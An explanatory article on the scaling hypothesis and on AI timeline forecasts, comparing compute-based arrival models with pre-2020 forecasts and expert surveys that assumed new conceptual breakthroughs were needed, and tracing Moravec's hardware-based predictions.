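# The scaling hypothesis and the AI forecasts that left it out

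## How a forecast turns computing power into expected capability

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that training simple neural networks with enough computation on enough data makes them generally capable. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses a large amount of arithmetic to adjust those numbers until the network does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A few pioneers of neural networks held the hypothesis decades ago, but it stayed unpopular. It drew wider attention after OpenAI built the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020). GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was over a hundred times larger, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do.

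Forecasts of human-level AI are older than either model. Most of those made before 2020 assumed that general capability would come from discoveries not yet made, and gave computing power a minor role at best. Other forecasters estimate a date mainly from how much computing power a capability needs and how fast the supply is growing. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the disagreement is about how much capability a given amount of computing power produces.

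### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explained in a 2022 guide to compute-based forecasting that FLOP/s is a rate that describes how powerful the hardware is. A powerful machine running for a day can deliver the same training compute as a weak one running for a year. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, which is equivalent to a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 3,640 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

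Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run with a known figure, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over three orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, doubling every 5.2 months.

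Forecasters track compute instead of data or ideas partly because it is easier to measure, since data and algorithms have no standard unit. Ease of measurement alone doesn't show that compute explains capability. History gives a better reason to track it. As Epoch AI noted, researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but the methods became competitive only when run on much more hardware.

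### The arrival equation

Take some capability, for instance the ability to do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional, which is one common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A basic compute-based forecast needs three quantities:

- C(t), the physical training compute of the largest training run in year t
- A(t), algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, so that A(2020) = 1, and A(t) = 10 means that one FLOP in year t does the work of ten FLOP in 2020
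- R, the compute requirement: the training compute that the capability would need with the methods of 2020

The capability arrives in the first year in which

C(t) × A(t) ≥ R

The product on the left is effective compute. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, split C(t) further into the FLOP a dollar buys and the dollars a developer spends on the run. These factors multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude per year.

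R is the awkward one, because nobody can look it up. Davidson gave it a fairly definite meaning: if someone had handed that much compute to the experts of 2020 and left them two to five years to experiment, they could have trained AGI. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated R from the computation in brains and in evolution, and stated it as a probability distribution rather than a number. (TAI is transformative AI, with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution.)

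In an example with invented growth rates, physical compute C starts at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. The requirement R is 3 × 10³⁵, twelve orders of magnitude higher. If efficiency A also grows by half an order of magnitude a year, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and the capability arrives in 2032, when C is 3 × 10²⁹ and A is a million. If efficiency grows by only a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, about 26 percent, the capability arrives in 2040. A lower requirement of 3 × 10³¹ makes both dates earlier.

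| Yearly gain in efficiency | Arrival if R = 3 × 10³¹ | Arrival if R = 3 × 10³⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 orders of magnitude | 2033 | 2040 |
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 2028 | 2032 |

Davidson's version of the equation has no term for training data, and it assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. The single multiplier A(t) is also a simplification. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements in language model training saved more at large amounts of compute than at small ones. To that extent, A depends on C, and an efficiency gain measured on small models may understate the gain at the frontier.

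### Two meanings of "capability per unit of compute"

The table's columns reflect different beliefs about what a given amount of training compute will produce if methods don't change. Such a belief is a compute-to-capability mapping, and R is one point on it. A forecaster can revise the mapping without anything becoming more efficient. Someone who thought in 2019 that no text predictor would ever do arithmetic without special training had reason to lower R for many capabilities after seeing GPT-3 do some arithmetic, even though the cost of the training run had not changed.

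The rows differ in the speed of algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI defines as improvement in algorithms and architectures that reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured this progress by retraining image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019, stopping each one when it matched the 2012 model AlexNet. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had. That figure measures the saving on a fixed task, so it doesn't show what a network would do with a million times more compute than anyone had yet tried.

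GPT-3 could do much more than its predecessor, but hardly any of the surprise came from algorithmic progress, A(t). Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes GPT-3's architecture as an obsolete one from early 2018, enlarged. Forecasters should have revised their mapping from computing power to expected capability, though it is easy to mistake a jump like GPT-3's for fast algorithmic progress.

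A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the other. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that Cotra's report had been right to bet on scaling but badly wrong about algorithmic progress, which it put at about 30 percent a year when the later estimate was about 200 percent. Someone could also have made the opposite error, reading the efficiency trend correctly but believing that no quantity of 2020-style training would ever yield general intelligence. For that person R is infinite, so good data on A(t) would not change the forecast.

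Errors in R and in the growth of efficiency also affect the forecast differently. In the example, overestimating R by four orders of magnitude makes the forecast date four years later when efficiency grows quickly and nearly seven years later when it grows slowly. Underestimating the growth of efficiency makes the date about five years later for the nearer target and eight for the farther one, because the error compounds until the target is reached. The errors can also cancel, since a low requirement with slow progress gives 2033 and a high requirement with fast progress gives 2032. Two forecasters may therefore nearly agree on the date while disagreeing about both the requirement and the rate of progress.

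### Waiting for ideas

The breakthrough assumption is that general capability requires conceptual discoveries whose timing does not depend on compute. In the arrival equation, R is infinite until somebody has the missing idea in some year T, and finite afterwards. The forecaster then estimates T from the history of research or from intuition, and has little need for C(t). Cotra allowed for something similar alongside steady progress. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she described a "breakthrough" as a change that takes the difficulty of training a transformative model from "impossible" to "broadly feasible".

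In its purest form such a forecast is a waiting time. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), worked one out in detail, though as a starting point for further evidence and not as his view of how AI research works. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the birth of the field, and who learned afterwards only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not appeared. Each calendar year counts as a trial that might have succeeded and did not. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, then on Davidson's preferred settings the chance in the next year, after n failures, is

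1 / (300 + n)

By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the yearly chance was 1 in 364. The chance over the sixteen years to 2036 was about 4 percent. A tenfold rise in the world's computing power would not change that estimate.

Davidson also ran the calculation counting each fixed percentage increase in the compute behind the largest AI systems as a trial. His central estimate for 2036 then rose to 15 percent, because he expected compute to grow fast enough to produce many trials in a few years. The new definition of a trial may not explain the whole rise, since this version also gives half its weight to a much later starting date. Still, the estimate depends heavily on what counts as a trial, and the record of failures does not show which definition is right.

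### The strong and the weak scaling hypothesis

Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, distinguished two versions of the opposing view. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks on ever more data. On this view, sophisticated behaviour appears because it is the easiest way to do well on so many varied tasks. For example, Branwen wrote, a network can memorise tens of thousands of sums but not all the arithmetic in a large part of the internet, and past some point the most compact way to predict the answers is to add.

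The weak scaling hypothesis holds that compute is important but not sufficient. People would still have to invent several components, roughly one for each major function of a mammalian brain, and each would work well only when it was large and expensive. Branwen attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he said compute was "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". This was an outsider's interpretation of how the laboratory chose its projects, and DeepMind had not published a doctrine under that name.

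In the arrival equation, R is finite for existing methods under the strong hypothesis, so algorithmic progress only brings the date closer. Under the weak hypothesis, R becomes finite only after the missing components are found. Unlike the breakthrough assumption, the weak hypothesis holds that more compute speeds up the search for those components, so T depends on C(t).

The strong hypothesis does not specify a value for R. A person could accept all of Branwen's argument and think the requirement was 10²⁶ FLOP or 10⁴⁰. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) similarly object that the hypothesis does not predict exactly which abilities will emerge and when. They use "weak" and "strong" differently from Branwen. Their weak version is that a model's error rate falls along a regular curve as compute grows, and their strong version adds that new abilities appear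 unexpectedly as the error rate falls. Branwen's weak hypothesis instead concerns components that nobody has yet invented.

### Input ranges and what "unmodeled" means

Forecasters rarely know any of their inputs well, so they give each one a range of values with probabilities attached. A Monte Carlo model then draws one value from each range, calculates the year the capability arrives, and repeats this many times. The forecast probability for 2035 is the share of draws in which the capability has arrived by that year.

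Forecast ranges often combine measurement with opinion. Epoch AI's interactive forecasting model, for example, takes its range for algorithmic progress from a study of image-recognition models. The central value is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80 percent interval from 0.244 to 0.775. If physical compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year and R is 3 × 10³⁵, the slow end of that interval gives 2036 and the fast end 2029. Progress on image recognition may not match progress towards general capability, so Epoch AI multiplied the rate by another uncertain factor, whose values came from a poll of its staff.

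Monte Carlo draws can also shift the central estimate. Davidson's 2023 model estimated the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best-guess inputs gave five years, while the median of the Monte Carlo runs was about three. Part of the difference arose because some combinations of inputs are contradictory. For example, if AGI needs only a little more compute than today's systems use, the gap between partial and full automation cannot be large.

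A Monte Carlo model cannot sample an equation that its author never wrote down. Modellers in other fields call this problem structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about the form of the equations. *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of large energy models, distinguishes it from parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about values such as the cost of a solar panel. Monte Carlo analysis is a standard way to handle parametric uncertainty, but energy modellers often do not apply it to structural uncertainty. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for medical guideline writers, recommends comparing the results of models with different structures.

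A forecast leaves the scaling hypothesis unmodeled if none of its equations let more compute produce general capability with existing methods. In practice, it also does so if it has such an equation but its range for R puts almost no weight on values that developers could soon afford. Strictly speaking, the second case is doubt about a number, but if only one draw in a thousand lands on an affordable requirement, the published median will look the same as if the possibility had been left out. A number that is simply wrong is a lesser fault because it can be replaced. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was much too low, but anyone with a better estimate could enter it and rerun her model.

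The waiting-time forecast can't be repaired that way, because its only evidence is the amount of effort so far and the absence of AGI, even when the trials are increases in compute. It would count GPT-3 only as an increase in compute that failed to produce AGI. Davidson knew this and deliberately left other evidence for a later update.

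## Forecasts before 2020 that waited for new ideas

Few forecasts before 2020 consisted only of a waiting time like the one Davidson later calculated. Most combined the assumption that a breakthrough was needed with hardware trends or expert opinion, so readers have to look closely to see which parts depended on compute.

### A model with separate inputs for hardware and knowledge

In 2009 the Singularity Institute, a small organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, put a forecasting tool called The Uncertain Future on the web. Visitors entered a probability distribution for each of several quantities, and the program combined them into a probability of human-level AI for each year up to 2070. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented the tool as a way to correct the habit of telling a single confident story about the future. Kurzweil,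 for example, had published a detailed timeline without probabilities.

The first inputs concerned hardware. Visitors estimated how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys) would last, then how much computing power a simulated brain would need and how much money the largest projects would have. Anyone unsure of an answer could load a ready-made distribution based on an expert's published remarks. For Moore's law, these ranged from Gordon Moore's guess that chips would reach a fundamental limit between about 2015 and 2025 to Kurzweil's claim that costs would keep falling for at least a century.

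The estimate of the brain's computing power was even more uncertain. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, collected published figures ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes about eighty years.

Enough hardware did not give anyone an AI in this model. A page on the site titled *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above* sets out the calculation for "neuromorphic" AI, which is software that copies a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its intelligence:

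P(brain copy by year t) = P(possible at all) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough knowledge by t)

The knowledge term covered brain scanning and neuroscience, and visitors entered it as a distribution over dates. On the second route to human-level AI, programmers would work from a theory of intelligence instead of copying a brain, according to The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This route had no hardware term, and visitors only stated when they expected it to succeed.

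One of the ready-made answers for the second route was based on a 2002 statement by John McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence. He wrote that "fundamental conceptual advances are required to reach human level AI", and that they might take five years or five hundred. The site turned this into a curve with its midpoint at about 2150 and two-thirds of its probability between 2076 and 2266. The midpoint was near 2098 for the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and 2050 for Jeff Hawkins, who wanted to build AI on the general principles of the brain.

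An example with partly invented numbers shows how little hardware could matter. Suppose a visitor thinks AI is 90 percent likely to be possible, enough hardware for a brain copy is 80 percent likely by 2070, and enough knowledge is 30 percent likely. The chance of a brain copy by 2070 is then about 22 percent. McCarthy's curve gives about 13 percent for the other route. The model treated the two routes as independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 32 percent. If the visitor becomes certain that the hardware will be there, that chance rises to only 37 percent, and even a machine a billion times more powerful would not raise it further.

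The model allowed research to speed up, but only through more intelligent researchers. The Uncertain Future included questions about embryo selection and other ways of raising human intelligence, and treated the resulting speed-up as if time passed faster. A catastrophe such as nuclear war could halt progress. More compute did not change how soon anyone found the missing knowledge.

The FAQ acknowledged that its independence assumptions were a simplification. For example, if a brain copy turned out to need every individual neuron, both the hardware and the scanning would be harder than expected, so the two uncertainties should be correlated. The scaling hypothesis proposes a different connection, in which training on a large enough computer produces much of what programmers do not know how to write. The FAQ's hardware inputs covered the computing power needed to run a brain-like program,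 but not the total compute needed to train one.

Rayhawk and colleagues described their method in similar terms. They wrote that they "freeze in a particular Bayes net model structure" and then let experts' impressions set the parameters. A Bayes net is a diagram of which quantities influence which others, with probabilities attached. They hoped that later versions would add more variables. A visitor in 2009 who believed in scaling could have moved the date for the second route earlier, but the model would have counted this as optimism about theories of intelligence, and later news about compute would not have changed the date.

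### If the software comes late

The separation of hardware from knowledge matched a common opinion in the field. Anna Salamon (2011), who had helped design The Uncertain Future, wrote in an essay on the consequences of human-level AI that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. Salamon thought that if they were right, the first human-level AI might arrive when there was already enough hardware to run it much faster than a human thinks.

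Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, had examined the same possibility more carefully. They began with an argument they attributed to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. Its first premise is that computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so processing power beyond the human brain's will become cheap within several decades. The second is that people will then probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

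Sandberg's blog post about their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), called the premise about hardware "pretty plausible" and noted that critics usually attacked the one about software, since people can have a fast computer without knowing what to run on it. The two researchers looked at the history of computing and found that better hardware had helped in fields such as chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often seemed to help more. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

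Sandberg inferred from this that AI was held up by serial bottlenecks, steps that people have to take one after another. Somebody has an insight, designs an experiment and has to wait for the result before knowing what to try next. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't replace a thousand people working for ten. If so, progress would be slow, intermittent and hard to predict, and faster computers would do little to speed it up.

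The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures the increase in available hardware, but nobody had used anything like a billionfold increase to train a single learning system. More hardware would also have helped little if researchers mostly ran programs that could not make use of it. Still, the figure was fair evidence in 2010 against the idea that cheap processors automatically bring intelligent programs.

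Shulman and Sandberg were mainly interested in what would happen if human-level AI arrived late. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little to run more copies. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose a human-level program could run on an affordable machine in 2030, but nobody works out how to write it until 2060. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the same money will by then buy a million times as much, enough to run a million copies. Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang. He drew the odd conclusion that pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late but change the world very abruptly.

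The breakthrough assumption affected the date in these forecasts and also implied that society might get hardly any warning, because one insight could end a long run of disappointing systems. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, developers should instead see capabilities improve as they pay for larger training runs, although the gains may still be uneven.

### What the expert surveys asked

The best-known forecast dates from before 2020 come from surveys. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The respondents came from a conference on the philosophy of AI, two conferences on artificial general intelligence, the Greek association for AI, and a list of the hundred most-cited authors in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked them by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent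 chance of a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and let them tick as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join separate modules for memory, planning and so on) and algorithms from computational neuroscience with 42 percent each. Artificial neural networks got 39.6 percent, faster computing hardware 37.3 percent and large datasets 35.5 percent. Methods that were "currently completely unknown" got 32.5 percent.

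More than a third of these experts chose each of the ingredients of scaling, so it would be too strong to say that they dismissed them. But the list had no option for a large neural network trained with large amounts of data and hardware, and the published percentages do not show how many people chose all three ingredients. Anyone who did might also have chosen unknown methods and thought those decisive.

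Müller and Bostrom looked for correlations between the approaches respondents chose and the dates they gave, and found none worth reporting. About 37 percent of respondents thought faster hardware would be among the largest contributors, but this apparently made no clear difference to when they expected human-level AI. With 170 answers and many options, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, the median of 2040 is not evidence that respondents favored any particular view of compute.

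The sample also had problems. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts by citations, and suspected that people who work on general intelligence tend to expect it early. The respondents who worked on general intelligence did give the earliest median, 2040, compared with 2050 for the most-cited authors. In Walsh's own survey, the median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

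Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed a larger and more uniform group. In May and June 2016 they contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. They also used a stricter definition, which required unaided machines to accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". On average, respondents gave this a 10 percent chance of happening within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

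Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in late 2019, after GPT-2 and before GPT-3. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 researchers gave a 50 percent chance of machines collectively doing almost all economically relevant work by 2060, slightly later than the 2058 it gives as the comparable figure from 2016. However, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang's team had reworded many questions and changed the definition, which rules out direct comparison for much of the data. The 2019 respondents did expect many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

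| Survey | Asked in | Answers | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2019 | 296 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |

None of these dates comes with a compute requirement, and averaging them hides differences in the forecasters' reasoning. Someone who answers 2060 might believe that today's methods would work with ten orders of magnitude more compute and that the hardware will take that long. Another person might answer 2060 because they expect AI to need about four more discoveries, at one a decade. The first person should change their date a great deal if they learn that developers are about to spend a thousand times more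 on training, but the second should hardly change theirs.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents a set of questions about how hardware progress and other inputs affect the rate of AI research, and two more about why people disagree about timelines. But they calculated the headline forecast only from the years and probabilities that respondents stated. An opinion about how much hardware speeds up research also doesn't give a value for the compute requirement R. For example, a respondent who held the weak scaling hypothesis could call hardware very helpful and still consider R infinite for now.

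Other results suggest that many respondents were not working from any single model. Some were asked when machines could do every occupation, which is logically close to asking when they could do every task. On average, they gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, instead of 45. Estimates for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years depending on where respondents had studied, although a machine that beats humans at every task could already do AI research. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected such a machine in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. If respondents had been dividing a compute requirement by a growth rate, the wording should have mattered much less.

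The same survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. The median respondent expected machines to write simple Python programs in about eight years, to write a good high-school history essay in just under ten, and to do publishable mathematical research in 43. A random subset of respondents considered each milestone separately. Respondents were not asked whether one system might reach several milestones together as a by-product of training on something else, which is the expectation that most distinguishes the scaling hypothesis.

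Some of the surveys assumed in their wording that a breakthrough was needed. Müller and Bostrom reprint a poll from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, where the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who voted, 6 percent thought people already understood enough, and 21 percent said never. A participant who expected a machine to learn to think without anyone understanding how brains do it had no good answer to choose. Grace and colleagues made the same assumption in their discussion, referring to "AI progress, which relies on scientific breakthroughs". They added that many individually unpredictable discoveries can still produce a regular trend, as they have in solar energy and genomics.

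### Lists of what was missing

Other experts stated the assumption outright and named the ideas they were waiting for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, listed his in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that machines still lacked the language and common sense they would need to learn from what people have written. They could not learn cumulatively, using concepts they already had to form new ones, as scientists do. They could not discover for themselves the high-level actions that let a person plan months ahead without considering each finger movement. They also could not manage their own mental activity by deciding what was worth thinking about.

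Russell did not think faster machines would fill these gaps, because a faster computer running the wrong program gets the wrong answer sooner. But he did not conclude that general AI was far off. He liked to compare the situation with nuclear physics in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms and Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction within a day. On this view, a breakthrough could come next year or in fifty years. Someone who accepts it should spread their forecast over a wide range of dates, and would need some further reason to choose a late median.

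Martin Ford collected similar opinions in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with 23 prominent people in AI. Eighteen of them gave a year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI, and the average was 2099. Only two let Ford publish their guesses under their names. Kurzweil gave the earliest year, 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, told Ford that machines would first have to learn how the world works largely by observation, as babies do, without people labelling the data. Language models trained to predict the next word also learn without labels, but they learn from text, and LeCun had a much richer kind of learning in mind.

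It is hard to tell in advance whether an item on such a list needs a new idea or just a larger network. In his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, described a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named Winograd schemas.

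A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, and the best recent result was between 50 and 60 percent. The panellist was confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90 percent within two years.

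That deadline fell around the start of 2019, and the panellist was right, though by less than a year. In February 2019 OpenAI reported about 71 percent for GPT-2 on the standard set of 273 schemas. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached about 90 percent with the language model RoBERTa, after training it further on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. In 2020 GPT-3 got about 88 percent without this extra training.

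This example supports both sides. Networks trained mostly to fill in missing words in a very large amount of text scored high on puzzles meant to test common sense, and nobody had to supply a theory of common sense first. But the networks were transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in June 2017, so at least one new idea did arrive in the meantime. A system can also solve such puzzles by using statistical regularities in the wording, so a high score does not prove that it has the common sense Russell was asking for.

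### Forecasts that fit the pattern less well

Some forecasts before 2020 did give compute a major role. Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* compared the brain's estimated capacity with that of the fastest supercomputer of the day, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. It then used Moore's law to calculate when machines would catch up. Bostrom argued that superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century was a serious possibility, though he put the probability by 2033 at less than half. Moravec had made forecasts of the same kind.

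Kurzweil used this method too. In a 2005 Forbes article, available as The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he estimated that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and that this would cost $1,000 by around 2020. He then said that the controversy had moved on to the algorithms, and that to get them "we need to reverse-engineer the human brain". His forecast also depended on knowledge that nobody had yet, but he expected it soon because brain scanning was improving so quickly.

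Survey respondents also considered an early arrival more likely than the medians alone suggest. Grace's respondents gave a 10 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2025, and Müller and Bostrom's gave a 10 percent chance of reaching their easier target by 2022. Some respondents may have expected existing methods to scale, while others may have thought, like Russell, that a new idea could turn up at any time. The published numbers do not separate the two groups.

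Forecasters before 2020 often assumed that AI needed a breakthrough, though some gave hardware a central role and others never said what they assumed. The hardware forecasts tied the date to compute, so slower progress in chips would mean later AI. But Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second is an estimate of the computing speed needed to run a mind once someone has worked out how to build it. A forecast based on scaling needs the total compute required to train a network until it learns a mind's abilities for itself.

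## Who expected scale to suffice, and what they predicted

Long before GPT-3, a few people expected large amounts of computing power to produce general AI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen names Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, and other writers add Ray Kurzweil, Paul Christiano and Rich Sutton. They made different claims. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg estimated when computers would match the brain and expected suitable programs to appear at about that time. Sutskever, Christiano and Sutton thought general learning methods would achieve a great deal with more computation, but did not say how much any particular ability would need. Amodei started from a similar belief and later helped to measure how a network's error falls as the network grows.

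Most of them put their views on record at the time, but outsiders know about Amodei's and OpenAI's thinking in 2017 mainly from accounts they gave years later, after scaling had succeeded.

### Waiting for hardware to match the brain

Moravec wrote the earliest of these forecasts, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), as a graduate student at Stanford's AI laboratory. The paper compared the human visual system with the laboratory's PDP-10 computer. The eye takes in about ten images a second, and Moravec guessed that the visual cortex applies about a thousand simple operations to each, which makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was about 1.6 million times too slow. A separate estimate based on the number of neurons also put the whole brain about a million times ahead of the computer.

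Moravec thought this gap explained why AI had disappointed people. In his view, researchers were spending their time looking for shortcuts that would run on weak machines, with no evidence that such shortcuts existed. He compared them to people trying to design an ideal aeroplane before anyone had a powerful engine, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly".

He based his date on computer prices. A thousand dollars bought a small computer roughly comparable to the PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them, but he thought human equivalence would take a million. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would put human equivalence "within reach" for a million dollars by about 1986.

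That did not happen, and Moravec's later figures show why. In 1998 he reported that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the war and every eighteen months during the 1980s, which implies about a sixtyfold increase between 1976 and 1986 instead of a thousandfold one. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had also grown, from about 10¹² instructions a second, the equivalent of a million PDP-10s, to 10¹⁴ by 1998.

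The essay drew a sceptical response within weeks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory, doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. McCarthy (evidently the writer) also noted that part of Moravec's claim could already be tested. By Moravec's figures, the PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. If brute-force methods for vision were known, as Moravec said, somebody could run one slowly and show that it worked.

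Nobody could, because nobody had the program. Moravec's best answer was already in his essay, which said that faster machines would let researchers compare many impractical schemes by experiment. Someone who waits two days for each image won't try many schemes. But this answer treats computing power as a way to find the right program, which is close to what Branwen later called the weak scaling hypothesis. McCarthy did concede that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase.

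Moravec kept forecasting. In 1991, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make possible robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. Seven years later he rated Navlab, a self-driving van with a 100-MIPS computer, as the mental equal of a housefly. (One MIPS is a million instructions a second.)

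The forecast that people now remember comes from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, which performs about a million detections of edges or movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. As a check, he estimated that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, had about a thirtieth of this power for its one task, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

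Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the computing power needed to imitate a human mind. He thought nobody would use one for this, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars was more useful for other work and millions of human minds were already available. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense once the computers running them cost about $1,000, which at the 1998 rate of improvement would be in the 2020s.

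Moravec's hardware forecast was good. In 2020 Nvidia launched the RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card that could do about 3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second. That is roughly a third of Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, though a graphics card is more specialised than the computers he had in mind. His reason for expecting AI to wait for cheap machines was weaker. A machine with the power he specified would have needed a century to train GPT-3, and OpenAI used a very expensive machine rather than wait for cheap ones.

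Moravec had come close to describing this. He noticed that programs for reading text and recognising speech relied more on learning as computers got faster. He also expected large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, to process big training sets and copy the results into many robots. A machine a thousand times more powerful than his 10¹⁴ operations per second could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks. But he never estimated how much computation the training would take, so the match with GPT-3 appears only when his numbers are combined in hindsight.

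The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link Moravec drew between hardware and progress. Moravec's evidence came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to depend on processing speed, and had chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Moravec replied that intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and Hanson asked why anyone should expect the knowledge to arrive at the same pace as the hardware. Moravec expected a growing robot industry to gather the knowledge bit by bit, whereas GPT-3 learned from text, mostly from the web, that people had written for other reasons.

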